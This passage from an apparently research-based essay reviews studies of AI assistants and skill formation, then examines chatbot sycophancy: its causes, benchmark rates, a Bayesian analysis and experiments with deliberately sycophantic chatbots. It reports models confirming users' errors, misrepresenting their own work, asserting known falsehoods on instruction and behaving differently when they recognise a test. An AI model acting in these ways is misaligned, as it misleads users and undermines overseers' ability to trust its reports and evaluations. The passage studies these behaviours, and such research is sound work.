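This is the closest of the learning experiments to a test of error detection. The assistant could give correct code, so the harm did not depend on wrong advice. Programmers without it ran into three times as many errors during the tasks, some involving concepts that the quiz covered, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. They had to work out what had gone wrong, so correct answers may deprive novices of the practice they need to recognise wrong ones later. But the quiz came immediately after a short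 session and did not ask people to judge an assistant's advice, so the long-term effect on error detection remains uncertain.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Programmers who had it write code and then asked questions to understand the code averaged 86%, while those who repeatedly asked it to fix their bugs averaged 24%. Shen and Tamkin sorted the 26 people who had the assistant into six patterns of use, so each average comes from only a few people. Participants also chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated or better prepared.

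Other experiments found harm, no effect or lasting benefit. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Bastani and colleagues, reports harm in high school mathematics. This bears on error detection only indirectly, in that a student who can't solve a problem alone has one fewer way to check a chatbot's solution.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several further experiments. In trials with a total of 1,222 participants, assistance improved immediate performance but lowered later performance without AI by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In a study of 117 people by Fan and colleagues, ChatGPT improved essays but had no detectable effect on what people learned. Those who used it also monitored their own work less, which might have made them less likely to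 notice mistakes.

In a study of 211 people who took supervised tests, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to an assistant raised scores on tests without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of this gain remained a week later. People who had used the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had used it to write text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

In an earlier programming study, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners with an AI code generator wrote much more accurate code while they had it. Without it, they did about as well as beginners who had never used it. A week later they did slightly better than that group, but the difference was not statistically significant. They had to modify code by hand during training, which may have given them the practice that Shen and Tamkin's participants could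 skip.

In several of these experiments, people learned more when they used AI to understand the work than when they used it to avoid the work. Participants were not assigned to these uses, so we can't conclude that how they used AI caused the difference. If it did, AI could widen the gap between learners over time, because students who already know more may find it easier to ask useful questions and follow the explanations. In the 2023 study, learners who started with more programming skill seemed to benefit more from the code generator.

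AI can also make it harder to tell who has learned. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) points out that two programmers can produce the same work with AI although only one has the skill. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The results fit the idea that tests without AI admit people who use AI alongside practice and exclude those who use it instead of practice. Yao inferred AI use from signs such as fewer attempts per problem, which could also reflect real skill. Even so, researchers who identify experts by the quality of their AI-assisted work risk counting some novices as experts.

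Novices may also lose some contact with the people who could correct them. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of how AI affects junior software developers, most participants said that learning with AI was faster but shallower. In 12 of the 13 accounts, developers asked AI instead of senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to use. They still asked colleagues about business rules and overall software design. Senior developers who no longer hear the basic questions have fewer chances to notice when a junior colleague has misunderstood something or the AI has given a wrong answer.

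## How does an assistant that agrees lead its user astray?

In most of the experiments described so far, the assistant's mistakes did not depend on what the user believed. But a sycophantic assistant tends to repeat its user's mistakes, so the people who most need correction are the least likely to get it. It can also mislead without stating anything false, by offering only evidence that fits what the user has said.

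### Why chatbots agree too much

The usual explanation is that developers train chatbots on human approval. They ask people which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict these preferences, and adjust the chatbot to score well with that model. If people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that is correct, the chatbot learns to agree. Sharma and colleagues gave an early version of this account in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) credits them with showing that chatbots often abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it because the training signal rewards agreeable answers over correct ones. Raters who know the subject can mark down an answer that agrees with a mistake, but raters who share the mistake have no reason to mark it down.

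The best-known case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". The company had begun to use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT as an extra training signal. According to techyes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong*, OpenAI said that this may have weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

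The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote on his blog that the company's biggest mistake was to trust the test results over these impressions. The expert testers noticed a problem that ordinary users apparently missed, but their expertise was in chatbots, and they had only a vague sense that something was wrong.

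Researchers still disagree about how much human approval contributes to sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which measures sycophancy at different stages of training, disputes the usual explanation. Batista and Griffiths, in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, list several causes that may operate together. A chatbot may treat a request for help with an idea as a request to support it. A model trained to continue text plausibly may favour examples that are consistent with what the user has said. Late in processing, a user's stated opinion may also override what the model has learned. If these other causes matter, better ratings would remove only part of the problem.

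### How sycophantic current models are

Many frequently quoted figures come from models that developers have since replaced. In 2025, Fanous and colleagues tested versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on mathematical and medical questions with SycEval, a benchmark that records whether a model changes its answer when a user disputes it. *How Sycophancy Shapes the Reliability of Large Language Models*, a summary from the United Nations University, reports that the models changed their answers in 58% of cases. That figure makes them look worse than they were, because the models corrected a wrong answer in 43.5% of cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 14.7%.

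A model that readily changes its answer when a user objects is more useful to an expert than to a novice. An expert can get a better answer by pointing out a real mistake, but a novice may object to a correct answer and lead the model to abandon it. The models in SycEval were most likely to abandon a correct answer when the objection included a citation, so a novice who cites a misread textbook may be more likely to end up with a wrong answer than one who only expresses doubt. Once a model had changed its answer to agree with the user, it kept agreeing in 78.5% of later exchanges.

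In 2025, Wang and colleagues measured something closer to the main worry about novices, that an assistant will confirm a mistaken belief. Batista and Griffiths report that a simple statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led models from seven families to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

Small changes in wording can alter such results, so no single percentage can describe how sycophantic a model is. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites a study in which asking "are you sure?" changed ten models' answers 46% of the time on average, and another in which models responded quite differently to an opinion when the user phrased it as a question instead of an assertion. It also criticises SycEval for varying the timing and strength of the user's objection together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

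Newer tests by outsiders often concern personal advice. In March 2026, Cheng and colleagues published one in *Science* that covered 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. According to Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean blog post on the study, people who read others' accounts of their own behaviour approved of it 39% of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of about 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where most commenters had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The study compares the models' answers with other people's opinions, so it shows how readily models take a user's side, but not how often they confirm a factual error.

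Another benchmark, ELEPHANT, includes framing sycophancy, which matters more for error detection. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) describes this as a model uncritically accepting the way a user frames a question, which keeps the user from correcting a flawed assumption. If the biology student from the first section asked why the drug doesn't work, a model could list accurate facts about drug failure and never mention that the trial was too small to show whether the drug works.

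When it released GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI reported significant advances in minimising sycophancy. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but that excessively discouraging or dismissive replies had become slightly more common. A model that discourages everyone gives no more information than one that praises everyone, so making a model less agreeable does not always make its replies better.

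These tests compare models with one another and are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user will meet the problem. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model probed the new model in about 4,100 simulated sessions, and another scored its behaviour on several dozen traits. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores are often hard to interpret because they depend on which situations the testers chose. It also found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew were false when it judged the claims fairly harmless. Those instructions came from the operator who sets the model up, so this weakness is related to sycophancy but is not agreement with a user's beliefs.

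OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra misrepresented its work on coding tasks about a quarter as often as the previous model did. But a model that becomes more honest about its own work may still praise a user's bad plan.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that in 43% of test conversations, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. The post criticises Anthropic for not estimating in which direction, or by how much, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The newest models probably agree less readily than those of 2025, but a user can't tell from these results how often a current assistant would confirm a mistake.

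### How agreement misleads a rational user

Batista and Griffiths show that an agreeable assistant can mislead even a user who reasons perfectly. Their analysis starts with a user who has seen some evidence, *d*₀, and assigns each of several hypotheses, h, a probability p(h|*d*₀). The user tells the assistant about one of them, h*, hoping to learn more.

An unbiased assistant would ignore h* and give an example from the world. A sycophantic assistant draws the example from p(d|h*), which means that it gives the kind of example one would expect to see if h* were true. The user doesn't know this and updates each belief by Bayes' rule, as though the new example, *d*₁, came from the world:

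p(h|*d*₀, *d*₁) ∝ p(*d*₁|h) × p(h|*d*₀)

The user becomes more or less confident in each hypothesis according to how well it predicted the example. Since the assistant picked the example to suit h*, confidence in h* tends to rise. If the assistant keeps supplying such examples, the user becomes more and more certain of h*, although the only real evidence for it is still *d*₀.

Suppose a user is trying to work out a rule for sets of three numbers. A narrow rule allows 10 sets, and a broad rule allows those 10 and 90 others. The broad rule is true, but the user considers the two equally likely and suggests the narrow one to the assistant. The assistant replies with one of the 10 sets that the narrow rule allows.

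If examples came up at random, that set would have a 1 in 10 chance of appearing under the narrow rule and a 1 in 100 chance under the broad one. The user's odds therefore move from even to 10 to 1 in favour of the narrow rule. A second example of the same kind moves them to 100 to 1, leaving the user 99% sure of a false rule. The user's only mistake was to assume that the examples were random rather than chosen by the assistant.

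One random example from the 100 sets would have refuted the narrow rule with probability 0.9, and two would have refuted it with probability 0.99.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that, on average, these conversations bring users no closer to the truth. Suppose 100 users consider the two rules equally likely, and half state the narrow rule and half the broad one. All 50 who state the narrow rule see an example that fits it. Of the 50 who state the broad rule, about 5 see an example that also fits the narrow rule, and the other 45 see one that refutes it. The 55 users who saw an example that fits the narrow rule now consider it 91% likely, and the other 45 consider it impossible. Everyone has become more certain, but average belief in the narrow rule is still 50% because the moves away from the truth offset the moves towards it.

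The general proof relies on the same balance. The chance that a user sees a particular example, averaged over all the hypotheses they might have stated, is the sum of p(d|h*) × p(h*|*d*₀). This sum is also the denominator of Bayes' rule, so the two cancel and the user's average belief stays the same.

Expertise can help because an expert more often starts from the right hypothesis. The same agreeable assistant then becomes a good source of evidence, since examples that fit a true belief also reflect the real world. If a user states the broad rule, the assistant draws from all 100 sets, and its first example has a 90% chance of ruling out the narrow rule.

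An expert may also know that the assistant chose its examples to agree with the user. For a user who stated the narrow rule and knows this, the chance of seeing any particular one of the 10 sets is 1 in 10 whichever rule is true, so the example leaves the odds even. The user learns nothing from the assistant but isn't misled by it. This protection depends on knowing how the assistant behaves, so a novice in the subject may have it when an expert doesn't.

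The result about averages assumes that people state each hypothesis in proportion to how strongly they believe it. If they always state the one they think most likely, agreement can drive experts and novices apart. Suppose novices think the narrow rule is 60% likely and experts think it is 40% likely. Every novice then states the narrow rule, and one example from the agreeable assistant raises their belief in it to 94%. Every expert states the broad rule, and one example lowers their belief in the narrow rule to about 9% on average. The gap between the groups grows from 20 percentage points to about 85, even though both used the same assistant and reasoned equally well.

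### The number-rule experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested their analysis with a version of a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed that the numbers had to be even and rise by two, and proposed sets like 8-10-12 that fitted their guess. The real rule was that the numbers increased, so these sets always fitted it too, and people didn't learn from them that their guess was too narrow.

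In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even. The 557 participants, recruited online, started with 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 then gave them another set. They did this three times. The researchers gave the model different instructions for different groups. The sets in the confirming, disconfirming and random conditions all followed the true rule, so those chatbots misled people only through their choice of examples.

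| Chatbot's examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Default GPT-5.1, with no instructions on choosing examples | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| Confirming, which fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Disconfirming, which broke the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Random, from a list prepared in advance | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

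The default chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. About 94% of the people who used the default chatbot ended with a wrong answer, yet on average they were more confident than when they began. The discovery rate was 23.6 percentage points higher in the random group than in the default group (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 34.0), which is strong evidence that the choice of examples mattered.

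The evidence that contradiction helps people find the rule is weaker. The disconfirming group found it more than twice as often as the default group, but the difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.043, one-sided test). The disconfirming group's smaller lead over the confirming group could be due to chance. Contradiction did make people much less sure of their wrong guesses, which is useful in itself.

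People found the rule about twice as often with independent examples as with contradictory ones. With about 100 people in each group, chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A more likely reason is that an example chosen to disprove one guess may suggest another that is still too narrow. Someone who guesses that the numbers rise by two might see 2-8-14 and conclude that they rise in equal steps. A random set such as 40-6-22 rules out both guesses and every other rule that requires increasing numbers. An assistant that always argues with its user still chooses its evidence based on what the user thinks.

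Another group talked to a chatbot that was told to praise their thinking enthusiastically but not told which sets to show. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with the default chatbot. Flattery is the most noticeable part of sycophancy, but a one-sided choice of examples may do more harm, and it could still mislead a user who has learned to ignore compliments.

More people dropped out of the random group than the confirming group, with 16.1% giving no final confidence rating compared with 1.8%. Random examples may have frustrated people who were doing badly, and their leaving would raise the group's measured discovery rate. But this can't explain most of the result. Even if 16% of the random group had dropped out and none of them would have found the rule, the group's discovery rate would still be about 25%, more than four times the default group's. The average changes in confidence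 are less certain, because nobody knows how the missing people would have rated their last guess.

The experiment did not compare experts with novices, and no participant could have had special knowledge of a rule the researchers had made up. People trained in testing hypotheses might have done better, but they had little chance to use that training because the chatbot supplied the examples. The task was also abstract and had low stakes, and the median participant finished in 5.4 minutes. Batista and Griffiths note that people's existing beliefs about politics or social questions might be harder to shift, or models might be even more agreeable about them.

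### What agreement does to the gap

A simple model, invented for illustration, shows how sycophancy could affect the accuracy gap between experts and novices. Working alone, the novice and expert from the measurement section are right 50% and 80% of the time. With an assistant that is right 90% of the time, the expert's lead shrinks from 30 points to 3.1. Now suppose that the assistant repeats the user's first answer in some share of cases, picked at random, and works as before in the rest. The user keeps the repeated answer, so is as accurate in those cases as when working alone.

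| How often the assistant echoes the user | Novice | Expert | Expert's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | 85.6% | 3.1 points |
| Half the time | 66.25% | 82.8% | 16.55 points |
| Always | 50% | 80% | 30 points |

If the assistant echoes its user half the time, the expert's lead rises to about 17 points. The novice loses about 16 points compared with the independent assistant, and the expert loses about 3. The novice loses more when the assistant corrects less often because the novice has more wrong answers to correct and accepts corrections more readily. Echoing half the time is not an extreme assumption for the models of 2025, given how often they agreed with wrong beliefs in the tests by Wang and colleagues, but it may be too high for current models.

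The assistant's accuracy depends on who is using it. When it repeats the user's judgment half the time, it is right in 70% of the novice's cases and 85% of the expert's. An expert who tries it and recommends it to a beginner will therefore overestimate how often it will be right for the beginner.

In this model, sycophancy removes the levelling effect of a good assistant, but it can't make the gap larger than it was without one. An assistant that only repeats the user's answer never changes it, however many times it does so. An's claim that agreement has a "multiplicative effect" on the gap describes confidence better than accuracy. In the example of the two rules, each agreeable reply multiplies the user's odds on the false rule by ten, but the user's answer was already wrong before the first reply.

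False confidence could widen the gap further if it leads people to stop checking. Suppose the novice and expert, working alone, would look over their first answers and correct 40% of their mistakes. The novice would improve from 50% to 70% correct and the expert from 80% to 88%, which leaves a gap of 18 points. If an agreeable assistant persuades both that they needn't check, they stay at 50% and 80%, and the gap is 30 points. If it persuades only the novice, the gap is 38 points.

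The result depends on how many mistakes the users would have corrected by checking. A novice who can correct only 10% of their mistakes would reach just 55% alone, so they would lose little by not checking. If the expert can still correct 40%, the gap without the assistant would be 33 points, and an assistant that stopped them both from checking would slightly narrow it. Agreement therefore widens the gap most when novices could have found their mistakes with some effort, such as students who have a textbook and know how to use it.

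Some indirect evidence suggests that agreement discourages further thought. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or an ordinary one. People who talked to the challenging chatbot wrote more and explained their thinking in more depth, while the ordinary chatbot had nearly the same effects as the validating one. But writing more about a personal problem isn't the same as checking an answer. The number-rule experiment can't settle whether agreement discourages further thought either, because everyone had three rounds and couldn't stop early.

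Experts may also be the ones who stop checking, because they have more reason to trust their first answers. If the expert in the example stopped checking while an unsure novice continued, the expert would stay at 80% and the novice would reach 70%. The gap would shrink to 10 points because the expert did worse than they would have by checking.

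## Do agreeable assistants mislead novices and help experts?

Researchers have tested how agreeable assistants affect novices, but the idea that they help experts is supported mostly by argument. The invented figures in the previous section imply that sycophancy harms novices more because they have more mistakes to correct. An goes further, arguing that experts can use it to their advantage.

### Novices with an agreeable chatbot

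*Invisible Saboteurs*, by Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, reports the most direct test on novices. The participants were 24 undergraduates who described themselves as familiar with the basics of machine learning but not expert. Most had taken an introductory course, and the group averaged three out of five on a short knowledge quiz.

Each student had to repair two programs, one that trained a model to predict people's incomes and one that trained a model to predict the quality of wines. The researchers had planted four mistakes in each. In the income data, for example, one group outnumbered the other ten to one, and the program did nothing to compensate. Students wrote down their theories about what was wrong and rated their belief in 12 statements about the program. They then worked with a chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes and rated the statements again. Every student used a sycophantic chatbot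 for one program and a corrective chatbot for the other.

To build the chatbots, the researchers gave a separate language model the solutions and had it list the misconceptions in each student's messages. Both chatbots received this list but not the full solutions. The researchers told only one chatbot to be sycophantic. The other tended to correct the student's misconceptions because it had the list.

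Students repaired the programs much better with the corrective chatbot. The researchers scored each repaired model by its F1 score, which combines the share of true cases the model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. On average, students achieved 49.3% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one. The latter was not significantly different from no improvement. Results varied widely, and some students made the model worse.

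This difference of about 45 percentage points probably overstates the harm of ordinary chatbots. An everyday assistant doesn't receive a list of its user's mistakes drawn up by a model that has seen the answers. The experiment therefore compared an exaggeratedly sycophantic chatbot with an unusually well-informed tutor, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that this may have amplified the effect. No student worked without a chatbot, so the results can't show whether the sycophantic one was worse than none.

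The researchers also asked students to tell the chatbot their theories. In pilot sessions, students who only asked what was wrong with the code got similar answers from both chatbots, because they had given the sycophantic one nothing to agree with. A complete beginner with no theory may therefore be less exposed to sycophancy than someone who has learned enough to form a wrong theory.

### Why the students did worse

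The students trusted the two chatbots to a similar degree. They put misconceptions to both at similar rates and acted on their advice about equally often. But over-reliance made up 47.4% of interactions with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% with the corrective one. One student asked the sycophantic chatbot about a mistaken theory, received irrelevant code that seemed to confirm it, and spent the next several exchanges trying to make the code run. The student said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

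The difference between 47.4% and 3% partly reflects how the researchers defined over-reliance. They counted an episode only if the student put forward a misconception, the chatbot confirmed it and the student acted on it, so a chatbot that rarely confirms misconceptions will produce few such episodes. The more informative result is that students followed both chatbots equally often, which means they did not adjust to the quality of the advice.

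Correction did not always work either. One student thought a model with only six input variables couldn't be overfitting, which means fitting its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. The corrective chatbot said the model was overfitting, but the student ignored the advice and later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability.

The belief ratings suggest that the sycophantic chatbot left misconceptions in place more than it strengthened them. Students became significantly less confident in their wrong beliefs after using the corrective chatbot, but not after using the sycophantic one. Neither chatbot significantly changed their confidence in their correct beliefs, and sycophancy had no significant effect on how many of the 12 statements they judged correctly. This fits the model in the previous section, in which an assistant that echoes its user removes the benefit of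 correction without adding new errors.

Only 7 of the 24 students noticed a difference related to agreeableness. The other 17 either saw no difference or attributed what they saw to something else, such as formatting or depth of explanation. Some blamed themselves, including one who thought the sycophantic chatbot had been less useful because of their own uninformed questions. Students rated the two chatbots as about equally helpful and reliable, but they recognised that the corrective one had offered more alternative ideas and felt they had improved the model more with it.

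Students who knew more about machine learning were no more likely to notice the sycophancy, and their knowledge did not significantly predict their final beliefs. This is weak evidence against the idea that knowledge protects people from sycophancy, because the sample was small and included no experts. The analysis also controlled for what students believed before the chat, which would reflect much of their knowledge. The main analysis did not test whether sycophancy did less harm to students who knew more.

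Sycophancy did less harm to students who used chatbots frequently. On a scale from −100 to 100, it lowered the accuracy of students' final beliefs by an estimated 22 points, but the drop was about 17 points smaller for frequent users. These users were no better at noticing sycophancy, so it is unclear what protected them. They may have had useful habits, such as asking for alternatives, or they may have differed in other ways.

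### Agreeable advice that still informs

An agreeable assistant can also improve decisions if it brings up things its user hadn't considered. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with about 1,500 American adults and 30 kinds of decision, including how much money to share with a stranger, how to divide savings between a safe account and an investment fund, and how much tax someone owes.

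Each participant faced ten of the decisions. For each one, they read the description, said which way they were leaning, and then decided, either without a chat or after chatting with a chatbot for up to four minutes. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. In some chats it had only a neutral instruction, and in others the researchers also told it to help people feel confident in their leaning.

The researchers compared people who leaned in opposite directions, such as towards sharing a lot of money or only a little. They measured, in standard deviations, the distance between the two groups' average final choices. If agreement pushes people further the way they already lean, a chat should increase this distance.

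| | Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | Distance between the two groups' choices |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot reduced the distance between people by about a fifth, even though its answers favoured the user's side. Of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% had expected the chats to push people further apart.

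Conlon and Schwardmann think that the chatbot's information outweighed its bias. About 38% of its arguments went against the user's leaning, and these were probably the ones the user had not thought of. Moving away from a first leaning is not always an improvement, but on tasks with a correct answer the ordinary chatbot also reduced people's errors by a modest 0.12 standard deviations.

With the more sycophantic chatbot, people hardly moved away from their leanings, but they did not end up significantly further apart than people who had no chat. It also tended to reduce errors less than the ordinary chatbot did, while making people more certain of their answers. Similarly, among the machine-learning students, strong sycophancy mainly deprived people of help they would otherwise have received. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is better evidence for this effect because it included people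 who decided without a chatbot.

The experiment provides little evidence about experts and novices, because each description contained most of what participants needed to know and the researchers did not measure their knowledge of economics or finance. The nearest substitute is a pair of comprehension questions that participants answered before each decision. The ordinary chatbot reduced the distance between the groups by 0.36 standard deviations when people had first got at least one question wrong, and by 0.19 when they had got both right. This suggests that mildly sycophantic advice may still be most helpful to people with the weakest understanding, but the difference between the two reductions was not statistically significant.

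People who used AI at least weekly also moved further from their first leanings than people who used it less. Together with the results for frequent users among the students, this is some evidence that experience with chatbots reduces the effect of sycophancy. But frequent users may just be more willing to follow a chatbot's advice, which would help them here because the advice was fairly good.

Even large differences in sycophancy may not matter when the user has no clear mistake for the assistant to confirm. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini instructions that ranged from putting accuracy first to putting agreement first. When a user in a benchmark test kept pressing for a different answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the version without such instructions 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%.

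Yet these differences had little measurable effect on people. In one study, 200 participants discussed a four-day working week and two other policy questions, chosen because they required no specialist knowledge. In another, 198 participants wrote complaint emails and revised them with the chatbot's feedback. How often people changed their opinions and how good their final emails were did not differ significantly between versions. With about 50 people per version, each study could have missed a modest effect.

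Sycophancy probably does the most damage when the user is wrong about something the assistant could have corrected. The machine-learning students had specific misconceptions, and the corrective chatbot had the information to fix them. People's opinions about the working week don't involve misconceptions of that kind.

### Conviction and self-regard

An assistant's agreement has clearer effects on how sure people feel. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people, in addition to the tests of models described earlier. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute in which most outside readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with those readers. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

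People who received the sycophantic replies felt 43% to 62% more "in the right" about the imagined disputes and 25% more so about their own. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends in other ways, by 21% to 28% in the imagined disputes and by 10% in their own. The comparison group received critical replies rather than no reply, so part of the difference may come from those replies making people less sure of themselves.

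People also had trouble recognising one-sided replies. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that participants rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots as equally objective, possibly because the chatbots rarely told people outright that they were right and instead defended them in neutral, academic language. For example, when someone had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed, a model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a sincere motive.

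*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect on political attitudes. Short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots also made people more inclined to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Overrating their intelligence could lead people to catch fewer errors, since those who think highly of their judgement have less reason to check it.

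The experiments agree that sycophancy changes people's minds mainly through one-sided information. Rathje and colleagues traced the more extreme attitudes to a one-sided presentation of facts, and people's enjoyment to validation. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than the chatbot's tone of agreement did, and that flattery predicted them least. In Batista and Griffiths' number-rule experiment, the harm also came from one-sided examples. Experts are better able than novices to notice which facts are missing, which is one reason to expect knowledge to help.

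None of these results shows whether agreeable assistants mislead novices and help experts. Cheng and colleagues checked whether the effect of sycophancy depended on demographics, personality or attitudes to AI, but none of these measures knowledge of a subject. Expertise would also be hard to define in their third experiment, since all the participants knew more about their own quarrel than the chatbot did. That knowledge did not stop sycophancy from making them surer they were right, although they may not have been impartial judges. Rathje and colleagues report average effects, which can't show whether well-informed people were less affected.

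### Do experts profit from deference?

An argues that an assistant that readily defers to its user lets an expert improve a draft with each correction, but also makes the harmful changes a novice asks for. An illustrates the expert's advantage with an invented example of two lawyers who use the same AI system on housing discrimination cases. The senior lawyer sees that the system's template relies on a legal theory that the local courts don't favour, and spots an exemption the system missed. The junior lawyer uses the template unchanged. An's account of deference is a conceptual model, not an empirical finding.

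A calculation, also with invented numbers, shows when the argument holds. Suppose a user asks for ten changes to a draft. Each good change removes an error and each bad one adds one. A deferential assistant makes all ten, while an assistant that uses its own judgement makes 90% of the good changes and 40% of the bad ones.

| Share of the user's changes that are good | Net errors removed, deferential assistant | Net errors removed, assistant with its own judgement |
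|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 6 | 6.4 |
| 95% | 9 | 8.35 |

With these numbers, deference is better only for users whose changes are good more than about 86% of the time. Experts may well reach that level when they correct flaws they recognise, since people tend to intervene where they are most certain. When the assistant defers, an expert whose changes are good 95% of the time avoids less than one error, while a novice at 50% ends up with 2.5 more. The gap between them therefore widens mainly because the novice does worse.

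The size of the advantage also depends on how well the assistant judges corrections. If it accepted every good correction and rejected every bad one, no user would do better with a deferential assistant. Experts need an assistant that accepts good corrections, which doesn't require it to accept every correction.

### The loss of a second opinion

The main objection to An's argument is that experts also make mistakes they don't recognise, and a deferential assistant can't warn them about these. Suppose an expert answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. An independent assistant gets 90 right, and its mistakes are unrelated to the expert's. The two will agree on 74 questions, and the expert will be right on 72 of them, or 97%. They will disagree on the other 26, which include 18 of the expert's 20 mistakes, so the expert will know which answers to recheck.

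An assistant that repeats the expert's answers agrees with all 100, including the 20 that are wrong, so its agreement doesn't help the expert find the errors. An expert who mistakes this agreement for an independent opinion will be about 97% sure of each answer, though only 80% of them are right.

Berger and colleagues found that people and AI tend to make mistakes on the same cases, so real assistants offer less protection than this example suggests. But an assistant that echoes its user offers none. An's argument and the objection can both be right, because they concern different mistakes. Deference helps experts when they have noticed a flaw in the assistant's work, but it harms them when they have missed one in their own.

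An assistant's opinion can lack independence even if the assistant has no tendency to agree with its user. In the brain MRI study described earlier, the language models relied on the readers' written descriptions, so they would not have received any finding that a neuroradiologist overlooked. A doctor who includes a suspected diagnosis in the description may influence the model further. A second opinion is most useful if the assistant examines the original evidence before receiving the expert's opinion.

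Experts may also be better than novices at persuading an assistant to accept their mistakes. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* describes a study in which models were more likely to agree with users who included evidence in their prompts. This helps when the user is right, but an expert who is wrong can usually supply better-sounding evidence than a novice can. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) also lists adjusting replies to a user's apparent expertise as a form of sycophancy. If models defer more to people who sound knowledgeable, they would challenge experts' errors the least. Neither source measures how much a credential or a confident technical style changes a model's answer, so this remains a plausible risk.

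### Can experts see through agreement?

Experts might avoid these problems by recognising sycophancy and discounting it. They can test the assistant by proposing an idea they know is bad, which novices lack the knowledge to do. Noshin and colleagues studied discussions on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT and found people running such tests. One user who was relying on ChatGPT to build a company proposed ideas with deliberately weak business logic, and the chatbot supported them all.

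These accounts show that some people detect sycophancy this way, but not how many, because people who never noticed it had no reason to post about it. Someone who has caught an assistant flattering them once may still believe it the next time, when they don't know the answer.

Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, doubts that experts are good at noticing when AI influences them. A neuroscientist who asks an assistant for comments on a grant proposal can tell when a suggestion gets the science wrong. But the comments also direct attention to some problems and away from others, so the neuroscientist can reject every suggestion and still come to see the proposal differently. Noticing that change requires monitoring one's own thinking, which is a separate skill from knowing the field.

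Requarth supports this with a study in which estate agents and students valued properties after seeing asking prices that the researchers had altered. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, but the prices influenced them as much as they influenced the students. The students admitted this influence, while most of the agents denied it. The study is only an analogy, because it involved neither AI nor flattery, but it does compare experts with novices, which the experiments on sycophancy do not.

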